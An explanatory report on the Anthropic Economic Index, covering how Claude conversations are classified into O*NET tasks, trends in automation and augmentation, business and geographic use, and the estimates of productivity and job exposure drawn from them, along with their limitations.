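# The Anthropic Economic Index: who runs it, its methods and its findings

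## Who runs the Index and how it turns conversations into statistics

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports, with open datasets and a public dashboard, on what people use Claude for. Anthropic, a company in San Francisco, makes the AI model Claude and sells access to it as a chat assistant, a coding tool and a service that other firms can build into their own software. For each edition, Anthropic takes a large sample of conversations, has Claude sort them by the work task they most resemble, and publishes the totals. Anthropic wrote in the March 2026 edition that the Index's purpose is to understand AI's economic effects early enough for researchers and policymakers to prepare.

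Six editions have come out since February 2025. Anthropic planned at launch to publish a follow-up every six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), but the gaps have ranged from one month to six.

| Published | Conversations from | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Work tasks and occupations |
| March 2025 | The weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 | Use of a new model |
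| September 2025 | August 2025 | Geography, and business use through the API |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | Five "economic primitives" |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | "Learning curves" |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026, including April and May | Daily rhythms, outputs and a survey of users |

The first-party API, called the API here, lets developers and businesses send requests from their own software directly to Anthropic. The primitives are measures of task complexity, skill level, purpose (work, education or personal use), AI autonomy and task success. Anthropic obtains them by having Claude answer the same questions about every conversation in the sample. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard still showed 26 June as its last update, and the June report was still the latest at the start of December.

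### The team and its place in the company

Kunal Handa and Alex Tamkin led the first edition. According to *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), Tamkin proposed the idea and led the design of the methods, Handa led the experiments, and Miles McCain built the technical infrastructure. Deep Ganguli, the head of Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, guided the project throughout. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and co-founder Jack Clark are also listed as authors.

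By January 2026 the company's Economics team had taken over the lead. *The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) lists Ruth Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory as lead authors, with Tamkin and McCain still among the contributors. McCrory has since become the project's public face. Marketplace's *Anthropic's head of economics answers our questions about AI* (2026) introduced him by that title in April, and by September he was chief economist.

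In March 2026 Anthropic moved the economists into a new internal body, the Anthropic Institute, alongside Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests the company's models. Clark runs it as Head of Public Benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reported a starting staff of around 30. The first hires Anthropic listed included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who came from OpenAI to connect the economics work to model training.

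Anthropic also pays outsiders to study AI and the economy. Its Economic Futures Program began in mid-2025 with awards of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits for using Claude, and asked for findings within six months. A year later the company turned the program into a $200 million fund. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets a minimum of $1 million per project, with most projects between $5 million and $30 million, and gives preference to large trials of policies such as retraining or income support. The company had found it hard to manage many small grants at once. It sought doctoral students for the original awards, but they will presumably now need a large institution to apply on their behalf.

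Beyond the Index, the team has modelled the American economy of 2030 in Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* and rated what robots can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examined hiring and output inside the company.

### From a conversation to a count

Suppose someone on Claude's free plan has a Python script that keeps crashing. The user pastes in the error message, Claude suggests a fix, the script fails in a new way, and the user pastes in the new message. Handa and colleagues use a similar example, which can illustrate the whole procedure of the first edition. Later editions have extended that procedure.

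For the main analysis, Handa and colleagues drew one million conversations from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, the chat website, between 16 and 23 December 2024. They left out business customers, so the sample could not include conversations on an employer's Team or Enterprise plan.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of the model, then judged whether each conversation possibly involved an occupational task. This was a low bar, so a conversation about fixing a broken script would pass. Ganguli told Axios that the filter left only conversations that are actually about work. But according to the paper, Claude still classed 23% of the screened conversations as non-work, and between 5% and 10% related to coursework. Handa and colleagues did not see this as much of a problem, because most of the non-work conversations still matched some occupation's tasks. Planning one's own meals, for example,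 matches the work of a dietitian.

The conversations that pass go through Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, which is Anthropic's system for studying chats without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system usually works. Claude summarises each conversation under instructions to omit private information; for the Python user, the summary might be "fix errors in a data-analysis script", with no name or employer. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm groups similar ones. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Claude then writes a title and description for each remaining group, again under instructions to leave out private details, and in a final pass deletes any descriptions that still contain them. Private details are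 not limited to those about individuals, so Claude would also delete a description that pointed to a 15-person business.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's grouping on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew in advance. Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Real conversations wander more than synthetic ones, so Clio may be a little less accurate on them. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private data in the final groups. But they acknowledge that Clio offers no formal guarantee of privacy, because mathematical guarantees are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions.

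In March 2026, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz challenged this protection in *CLIOPATRA*. Using synthetic medical chats and a local copy of Clio, they recovered private details and concluded that Clio's layered safeguards are insufficient. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on the feasibility of such an attack, and described mitigations it was considering. In August, Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reported that privacy specialists at Imperial College London had spent two weeks on outputs from a related project without managing to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit does not rule out their attack.

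Clio normally derives its groups from the conversations themselves, but the Index needs fixed categories. It takes them from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which holds nearly 20,000 descriptions of work tasks. Because that list was too long for Claude to process at once, Handa and colleagues used Clio's grouping method to arrange the tasks in a tree, with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and the 19,530 original tasks at the bottom. Software sorted the task descriptions into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude then proposed broader headings for each neighbourhood, removed duplicates, assigned every task to the best heading, and renamed the headings to fit their contents. Each level was designed to be smaller than the one below it by the same factor, √(19,530 / 12), or about 40. That would put some 484 headings in the middle, close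 to the actual 474.

For each conversation, Claude picks one of the 12 groups, then a heading within that group, then a task under that heading. The Python conversation would go into computing, then to a heading about programming and debugging computer systems, and finally to a task such as modifying software to correct errors. Choosing in steps keeps each choice manageable, with about 40 options on average below the top level. But if Claude picks the wrong group, it also ends up with the wrong task.

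Handa and colleagues convert task counts into occupation counts using O\*NET, which links each task to one or more occupations. They divide each task's conversations equally among the occupations that share it, then add up each occupation's portions across all its tasks. If 900 conversations involved a debugging task common to three occupations, each occupation would receive 300. Equal division is a convenience, and the actual split among the people who do such work may be far from equal.

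Separately, Claude assigns each conversation to one of five patterns of collaboration. The Index uses these patterns to distinguish automation, in which Claude does the task with little input from the user, from augmentation, in which the two work together.

| Pattern | Counts as | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, with minimal interaction |
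| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task and corrects it in response to outside feedback, such as error messages |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | User and Claude refine a piece of work together |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks for an explanation |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user brings finished work for Claude to check and improve |

The Python conversation is a feedback loop, so it counts as automation even though the user was at the keyboard throughout. The user mostly relayed messages between the computer and Claude, and each step depended more on the error messages than on anyone's judgement. If the user had suggested a different approach after the first failure, the conversation could easily have been labelled task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

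The border between feedback loops and task iteration has not become clearer over time. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic illustrates the feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. In the first paper, a user who asked for a draft marketing strategy and then for some concrete metrics was an example of task iteration. The difference between the two requests is hard to see, so comparisons of automation shares across editions call for caution.

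Before publication, Handa and colleagues dropped every task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts, partly for privacy and partly to reduce noise. This removed rare tasks but kept common ones such as debugging. The threshold is still low, since 15 conversations in a sample of a million can be enough for the paper to list a task as one with AI usage.

Handa and colleagues also checked by hand how Claude had sorted the conversations. They read 150 conversations and judged the assigned category acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level of the tree, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% for individual O\*NET tasks. In a check of 150 conversations for the collaboration patterns, the raters agreed that Claude had chosen the best label 90.7% of the time. These scores are respectable, but the checks had some weaknesses. With a sample of 150, the 86% figure has a margin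 of error of five or six percentage points. Judging a category acceptable is also a looser test than judging it the best. The conversations came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, because the privacy policy let the researchers read those, and Handa and colleagues accept that they probably differ from ordinary use.

### What the method cannot see

The procedure classifies conversations without information about the people who hold them. The Python user's conversation counts toward programming occupations whether the user is a software developer, a biologist analyzing data or a student doing homework. The Index's figure for an occupation is therefore a figure for the tasks that O\*NET associates with it. The chat record also doesn't show whether the user ran the repaired script, rewrote it or gave up after the conversation ended.

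O\*NET also has limitations because it describes American jobs, while people use Claude all over the world. It is static, so it has no entry for kinds of work that AI has only just created. Many of its descriptions are so general that several would fit the same conversation equally well.

The rule of one task per conversation also loses information. If the Python user then asks for help with a cover letter in the same chat, one of the two requests isn't counted. Handa and colleagues tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and got similar results overall, so the rule probably misdescribes individual conversations more than it distorts the totals. They also counted accounts instead of conversations, in case programmers who open many short chats were inflating the totals, and the pattern across occupations barely changed.

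A deeper worry is that Claude itself judges what each conversation was about and, since January 2026, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) warns that results are sensitive to the wording of a question, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Its appendix adds that when a question requires a judgement on every conversation, Claude will give one even when it has little evidence. Both warnings come from a project with outside researchers, but they also apply to the Index, especially to measures such as success, which have no external list like O\*NET to constrain the answers.

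Every edition before June 2026 relied on seven-day samples, and a single week can be unrepresentative. The main sample for the first paper, for example, ended two days before Christmas. For the June edition, Anthropic began sampling a slice of conversations every day, at a rate high enough to show hourly patterns. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, groups of tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a one-week sample from mid-April would have overstated how often people usually use Claude for tax help. The new sampling makes comparison with earlier editions harder, especially because the June report often combines ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, a newer product in which Claude can work for long stretches on its own.

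### A company measuring its own product

Anthropic sells the product that the Index measures, chooses the questions and holds the records. The August 2026 article *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes the researcher Anka Reuel on AI companies' usage reports in general: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

Anthropic releases a good deal of aggregated data with its reports. Outside economists can recombine the counts, compare them with employment figures and dispute the company's interpretation. But they cannot check whether Claude sorted the conversations correctly, because the rule that protects users' privacy prevents anyone from going back to the conversations.

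In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, put their own questions to Claude usage data, with about 250,000 conversations for each team. By Anthropic's account, its contracts left the teams free to publish inconvenient findings and limited the company's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, confidential business information and research accuracy. Claude answered the questions on Anthropic's servers, so the teams got no independent reading of the conversations. Anthropic's staff inspected the results before sharing them, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study. They also withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because they suspected that its wording had misled Claude.

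Anthropic's commercial interest does not clearly favour one result. A company that sells AI benefits if its product looks capable of doing whole jobs, but also if it looks like a help to the people who hold them. The published results have not always supported the second image. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported from the third edition that automation had overtaken collaboration for the first time, and publishing that result counts in Anthropic's favour. The company seems unlikely to invent numbers. A subtler risk is that it may never ask questions that could have awkward answers, or never publish those answers, and open datasets do not prevent that.

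McCrory discussed the tension at a Harvard forum in September 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), he wants to help Anthropic understand the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its own decisions. He also said that his team is exploring whether the company can steer its technology towards complementing workers instead of replacing them, and that he does not know if this is possible. The aim is worthy, but it gives the team that measures automation and augmentation a stake in seeing the balance move towards augmentation.

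## What the usage records show about tasks, automation and place

### Tasks

Computing has been the largest category of work in every edition of the Index. In the first sample, from December 2024 and January 2025, Handa and colleagues matched 37.2% of conversations to tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which make up about 4% of American employment. Arts, design and media came second at 10.3%, probably because many people use Claude for writing and marketing. Very few conversations involved physical work.

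Handa and colleagues also measured the share of each occupation's tasks for which people used Claude. About 36% of occupations showed use in at least a quarter of their tasks, 11% in at least half, and only about 4% in three quarters or more. Physical therapists were right at the 25% mark, because people used Claude for the job's research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment. By November 2025 the 36% had grown to 49%, but this is weaker evidence of deeper use than it appears, because Anthropic reached the newer figure by combining the tasks from several samples, and a running total cannot fall. When Anthropic (2025) repeated the original calculation on a single new sample for the second edition, the result hardly changed, and the February 2026 sample added almost nothing to the running total.

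On Claude.ai, computing peaked at 40% of conversations in March 2025, then fell to 36% in August, 34% in November and 35% in February 2026. These are shares, so the number of coding conversations may well have grown throughout. Anthropic attributes the lower share partly to programmers moving to Claude Code, its coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands in long chains. Claude Code makes up a large part of the API sample, where computing rose from 44% in August to 46% in November. In March 2026 Anthropic reported a 14% increase in the API and an 18% decrease on Claude.ai since August. The 18% decrease doesn't match a fall from 36% to 35%, perhaps because Anthropic calculated the two on different bases.

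Programmers have also shifted from fixing code to creating it. By August 2025, creating new code had risen from 4.1% to 8.6% of Claude.ai conversations, while debugging had fallen from 16.1% to 13.3%. The change in Claude Code was larger. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In that period, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%.

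Education's share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 9% in the first sample to 12% in August 2025 and 15% in November. Much of this was help with coursework, which varies with the time of year. When Claude sorted conversations by purpose, coursework fell from 19% in November to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Work stayed at about 46%, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% as new users asked about sports results and home maintenance.

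Science's share has been less steady, rising from 6.3% to 7.2% by August 2025 and then dropping in November, both on Claude.ai and in the API. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examines 207,000 research sessions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, though Anthropic estimated that it takes up only 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed thought coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. Researchers seem to use Claude most for tasks where it is convenient, which may not be the tasks where they most need help.

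In June 2026 Anthropic began recording what Claude produces in a conversation as well as the task the conversation resembles. In chat and Cowork, 93% of conversations produced some output, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. An explanation in the chat window counts as an output, so the 93% does not measure finished work. Personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* covers 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026. The largest of its 20 categories was business process and operations, which includes chores such as gathering scattered updates.

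### Automation and augmentation

The Index's best-known series is the split between automation and augmentation. On Claude.ai it has run as follows:

| Conversations from | Automation | Augmentation | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 43% | 57% | 27% |
| February and March 2025 | 43% | 57% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

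The early figures have no category for conversations that fit none of the five patterns. Anthropic later restated the first row as 41% and 56%, with the rest unclassified.

Little changed between the first two samples, except that the share of learning conversations rose from about 23% to 28%. The August 2025 figures drew more attention because the share of directive conversations had risen by 12 percentage points. Appel and colleagues suggested that better models were getting tasks right the first time, or that users had learned to delegate.

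At least half of the apparent rise in automation came from a change in the model that labels the conversations. Anthropic had replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4. When Appel and colleagues ran the August conversations through the older model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%, and it would probably not have overtaken augmentation. Directive use still rose significantly, and across many kinds of work, so some of the change was real.

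The reversal in November deserves the same caution. Automation fell by four points, the same size as the gap between the two labellers in August, and Anthropic had by then changed the labeller again, to Sonnet 4.5, and added subscribers to the expensive Max plan to the sample. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory, had encouraged people to collaborate, but thought the underlying trend was towards automation. A flat line would fit the four samples nearly as well as that trend. In February 2026 augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again, through more learning and validation.

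The movement of programmers out of chat makes the series even harder to interpret. Anthropic (2025) compared coding in Claude Code and in chat, using 500,000 interactions from one week in April 2025. Automation made up 79% of conversations in Claude Code and 49% in chat. Directive conversations were more common in Claude Code (43.8% against 27.5%), and so were feedback loops (35.8% against 21.3%). Within chat, software conversations were about seven percentage points more automated than the rest. When programmers leave chat for Claude Code, the chat figures therefore shift towards augmentation, even if the people who remain use chat as before.

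The same study found that people mostly used Claude to build the visible parts of websites and apps. JavaScript and TypeScript accounted for 31% of queries, and HTML and CSS for another 28%. Start-up work made up 32.9% of Claude Code conversations. Anthropic's summary gives 13% for large enterprises, but the body of the article gives 23.8%, so the gap was probably much narrower than in the summary. Claude guessed both the start-up and enterprise shares from limited context.

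### Who decides, and what the labels leave out

A conversation can count as automation even when Claude has little to decide. If a user asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French, Claude does the whole task but has few choices to make. A separate autonomy rating, from 1 to 5, measures how much Claude decides. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork.

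About two thirds of this gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so took a single prompt. Claude Code users more often choose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with the mid-range Sonnet. The product seems to matter more than the model, though people who choose a coding agent may be keener to delegate.

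Even in Claude Code, users make most of the larger decisions. Anthropic had Claude list the meaningful decisions in the sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and identify who made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was done, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The study excludes sessions that run without a person, where the users' share would presumably be lower.

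In the March 2026 edition, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer ones to hand over whole tasks and more likely to refine work with Claude. Anthropic had previously speculated that people would delegate more as they gained experience. The longer-standing users were also seven percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and Claude judged their conversations successful about five points more often. The gap in success was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and four after further controls for model, country and purpose.

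This may reflect learning by doing, but early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start, and people who got little out of Claude will often have stopped using it before the sample began. Knowledge of the subject also differs from experience with the product, and a person who knows exactly what to ask for can delegate more at once. In Claude Code, Anthropic found that a typical prompt from an expert in the task led to 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice.

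None of these measures shows whether Claude has replaced a worker. Handa and colleagues point out that users may edit Claude's answer after they leave the chat, in which case a conversation labelled as automation was really part of a collaboration. A person can also automate one step of work they still lead, as when a lawyer has Claude translate a clause of a contract she is negotiating. Conversely, if augmentation lets three people do the work of four, the fourth may lose their job even though Claude never automated a task. The categories fit coding agents even less well. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2025 that these tools blur the line between automation and augmentation, and that the scheme would probably have to be extended.

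### Business use through the API

API requests cover a narrower range of tasks than chat conversations and involve more office work. For August 2025, Appel and colleagues sampled a million records from customers who accounted for roughly half of API use. Computing made up 44% of the sample and office and administrative work about 10%. Education made up 3.6%, compared with 12.3% on Claude.ai. Around 5% of the traffic was for developing and testing AI systems, and 4.7% was for marketing materials. By November, office work, including sales emails, invoices and calendars, had reached 13%. In February 2026 Anthropic highlighted two uses whose shares had at least doubled in three months: sales outreach, and automated trading and market monitoring.

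In the August sample, 77% of records counted as automation and 12% as augmentation. One would expect this from software that sends a request and passes the answer on. The automation figure may be too high, because each record holds a single request and its reply, with no link to earlier ones. If a person revises a document over ten requests, the Index records ten separate exchanges, and some of them will look like complete delegation. The automation share was about three quarters in November and fell sharply in February 2026. Claude Code's share of the traffic was growing, so the fall may reflect a different mix of customers and products more than a change in how firms work.

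Appel and colleagues also examined whether cost limits business use. API customers pay by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, so tasks that need more reading and writing cost more. Across broad groups of occupations, a 1% higher cost per task went with 3% more use. This partly reflects programming, which is expensive but which Claude does well. Among similar tasks, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use, so a 10% price cut might raise use by only about 3%. Appel and colleagues conclude that Claude's abilities and the value of the work matter more than cost. But the comparison covers only Anthropic's own prices, and a cheaper rival could still draw customers away.

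A shortage of context may be the larger obstacle. Across tasks, inputs that were 1% longer went with outputs only 0.38% longer, so tasks with twice as much input had about 30% more output. Appel and colleagues treat long outputs as a rough sign of complex work and infer that such work needs a lot of background. Programmers usually have this background in one place, the code repository. A sales strategy may depend on things that account managers know but have never written down, and a firm would have to collect these before Claude could use them. The inference is plausible, but the pattern could also arise partly because some models do worse with very long inputs.

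### Place

Anthropic compares places with the AI Usage Index, which is a place's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64). In August 2025 the United States produced 21.6% of Claude.ai conversations and had an index of 3.62, meaning that its share of use was about 3.6 times its share of the population. This implies that it had about 6% of the working-age population in the comparison, which presumably leaves out countries where Claude is unavailable. India had the second-largest share of conversations, 7.2%, but an index of only 0.27 because its population is so large.

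Israel led with an index of 7, followed by Singapore at 4.57 and Australia at 4.10. Germany stood at 1.84 and Nigeria at 0.2. Appel and colleagues found that a 1% higher GDP per working-age person went with 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would use Claude about 62% more. The relationship was the same in November. Anthropic cautions that income may be a proxy for other factors, and richer countries do tend to have better internet connections and more office workers. The index covers only Claude, so a country where people prefer another chatbot will rank low however much AI they use.

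People in low-use countries also use Claude differently. Coding made up over half of use in India in August 2025, compared with about a third worldwide. Users in low-use countries leaned more towards automation, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for the mix of tasks. Appel and colleagues suggest that early adopters in any country may be more inclined to delegate, but say this is speculation.

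Within the United States, Washington, DC (3.82) and Utah (3.78) scored well above California (2.13) in August 2025. Some of Utah's traffic looked like coordinated abuse, though Appel and colleagues did not think it accounted for the results. Income explains less than half of the variation among states, whereas the share of workers in computing occupations alone explained nearly two thirds of it in November.

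Use became more even across the states between August and November 2025. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state uses Claude equally per person, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. To estimate how long full convergence would take, Anthropic used a simple model:

ln(index now) = β × ln(index three months earlier)

If β is 1, the gaps never close, and the smaller it is, the faster they shrink. A plain regression gave 0.77. But a small state that happens to have many conversations in one sample will usually have fewer in the next, which looks like convergence even if underlying use hasn't changed. Anthropic corrected for this noise by predicting each state's August use from its workforce, which raised β to between 0.86 and 0.89. A state that starts with an index of 2 would fall to about 1.3 after a year if β is 0.77, and to about 1.5 if it is 0.89. Closing 90% of the gap would take a little over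 two years in the first case and nearly five in the second, which is the basis for the published estimate of two to five years.

Anthropic revised the estimate to between five and nine years after adding the February 2026 sample. That would still be several times faster than the roughly 50 years that important technologies took to spread across the country, but it extrapolates from six months of data to the next decade. Use is not converging across countries in the same way. Between the November and February samples, the 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%.

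## What Anthropic infers about productivity and jobs, and what users say

Anthropic needs more than conversation counts to study how much time people save and what happens to their jobs. To estimate the time saved, the company has Claude guess how long each task takes with and without its help. To study jobs, Anthropic's economists compare Claude use with official employment statistics. Since April 2026 they have also surveyed users.

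### From minutes saved to economic growth

For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude estimated how long the tasks in 100,000 Claude.ai conversations would each take a competent professional with the right skills, background information and tools. It also estimated how long each user had spent with Claude, including time to read and review the answers. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and the time saving was about 80%.

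Anthropic then took the median estimates for each O\*NET task and added up the savings across the economy:

gain = sum over all tasks of [occupation's share of US wages × task's share of the occupation's working time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)]

The natural logarithm of the speedup is 0.69 for a task done twice as fast and 2.3 for one done ten times as fast. The wage shares come from official statistics, but Claude also estimated how workers divide their time, including that programmers spend 23% of theirs writing and maintaining code. Tasks missing from the sample count as no gain.

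The largest time saving Anthropic reports is for curriculum development. Claude estimated that this work would take 4.5 hours without AI, worth about $115 at teachers' average pay, and that users had finished it in 11 minutes. That is a saving of 96%, and the log of the ratio between the two times, ln(270 ÷ 11), is 3.2. If the task filled 5% of the working time in an occupation that earned 1% of all US wages (both invented figures), it would add 0.01 × 0.05 × 3.2, or 0.16%, to national productivity.

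Across all tasks, the savings add up to a one-off gain of nearly a fifth in output per hour worked. Anthropic assumes that AI will take ten years to reach the whole economy, which gives 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. That would roughly double American productivity growth, which has averaged 1.8% since 2019. Software developers account for 19% of the gain. Anthropic calls this an exercise and not a prediction, because the estimate assumes that everyone adopts the models but that their abilities stay at the autumn 2025 level for a decade.

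The calculation also applies the speedup in the sampled conversations to every instance of the same task. People probably bring Claude the instances where they expect it to help most, so the average lesson plan or financial analysis may benefit less.

Anthropic tested how well Claude estimates task length on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had logged their actual hours. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is a good result, since Claude saw only a title and description. But Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and the test covers only software. Anthropic reports no similar test for the time people spend with Claude, which is the other half of the comparison.

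Work done after the chat ends is a bigger problem. Anthropic instructs Claude to allow for some of it, such as running code, but Claude cannot see this work, and Anthropic accepts that later checking and polishing are not counted. If the teacher spent another half hour checking the curriculum, the saving would still be 85%, but the logarithm would fall from 3.2 to 1.9, and the task would add about 40% less to growth. Randomised trials have typically found smaller savings than Claude estimates. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and less than zero, though some of these trials used older models.

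### Allowing for failure and bottlenecks

By January 2026 Anthropic could also allow for failed tasks, because task success is one of the economic primitives. The five primitives rest on nine estimates by Claude:

| Primitive | What Claude estimates |
|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time needed without AI, time spent with AI, and whether the conversation holds several tasks |
| Skill level | Whether the user could have managed alone, and the years of schooling needed to understand the prompt and the reply |
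| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use |
| AI autonomy | How much Claude decides, from 1 to 5 |
| Task success | Whether Claude completed the task |

Anthropic compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and claims only that their general direction is right. The exact figures are certainly imprecise. In the November 2025 sample, Claude estimated that the average Claude.ai task would have taken 3.1 hours without AI, more than twice the earlier estimate of 1.4 hours, although Anthropic had barely changed the question. A different way of averaging may explain part of the increase.

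Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records. Chat users can correct mistakes as they go, whereas each API record holds a single exchange. Harder tasks had larger speedups but slightly lower success rates. On Claude.ai, prompts that needed a high-school education to understand had a ninefold speedup, and those that needed a college degree had a twelvefold one. The success rate fell from 70% on tasks below high-school level to 66% on college-level tasks.

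Anthropic used these figures to answer two criticisms of the 1.8-point estimate, without naming the critics. One was that Claude is unreliable, so people who have to check its work gain less than the raw speedups imply. Anthropic multiplied the logarithm of each task's speedup by the task's success rate, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points a year for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API.

This correction is fairly mild. At the average success rate of 67%, the curriculum task's 3.2 becomes 2.1, equivalent to the job taking 32 minutes. If Claude failed completely a third of the time and the teacher had to start again by hand, the job would take about 100 minutes on average. Anthropic's method fits better if workers know in advance which parts of a task Claude can do and use it only for those. The correction also adds no time for checking answers that turn out to be right.

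The other criticism was that some tasks are bottlenecks. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. At the suggestion of economist Pascual Restrepo, Anthropic recalculated the gain with different values for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily workers can shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up. The original estimate implicitly sets it at 1. At 0.5, slow tasks limit the gain from speeding up the others.

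| Extra US productivity growth, percentage points a year | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings alone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottlenecks | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the gain from time savings alone would be 2.2 to 2.6 points instead. The bottleneck case looks more realistic for most jobs, since a teacher, for example, can't replace teaching with extra lesson plans.

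The January report also replicated the original 1.8 points, but this is not independent confirmation. Its sample was ten times larger and so contained many more rare tasks, each of which adds to the total. Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, and says in a footnote that it chose this threshold because it reproduced the earlier result. Without the threshold, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year, so the choice of which rare tasks to count matters more than either correction.

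### How much of a job Claude touches

Anthropic also used the success rates to estimate how much of a worker's day Claude could handle successfully in each occupation, weighting each task by how long it takes and how often it comes up. Data entry workers rank near the top even though only two of their nine tasks appear in the records, because Claude does well at the one that takes most of their time. Microbiologists rank lower than a simple count of tasks would suggest, because they spend much of their day on laboratory work.

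The tasks in the records require an average of 14.4 years of schooling, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the economy. If AI took over these tasks, the work left in most jobs would require less skill. Travel agents, for example, would lose trip planning but still handle ticketing and payments. Property managers would be an exception, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep the negotiations. This thought experiment assumes that tasks disappear from a job once Claude can help with them, and that nothing replaces them.

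To look for effects on employment, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, introduced a different measure, observed exposure. It combines Claude use with ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 of whether a language model, alone or with added software, could halve the time a task takes. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the formula. A task scores zero if it has fewer than 100 work-related observations or if the 2023 ratings put it beyond a language model. Otherwise:

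task score = ½ + ½ × (automated work chats + API requests) ÷ (all work chats + API requests)

observed exposure = sum over the occupation's tasks of (share of working time × task score)

A task that people do only in collaboration with Claude scores 0.5, and a fully automated one scores 1. The following occupation is invented:

| Task | Share of time | Work chats | Of which automated | API requests | Task score | Adds to exposure |
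|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 50% | 400 | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | 35 points |
| Checking invoices | 30% | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visiting clients | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The occupation's observed exposure is 35%. Ten more chats about invoices, none of them automated, would bring the invoice task up to the minimum and raise its exposure to 50%.

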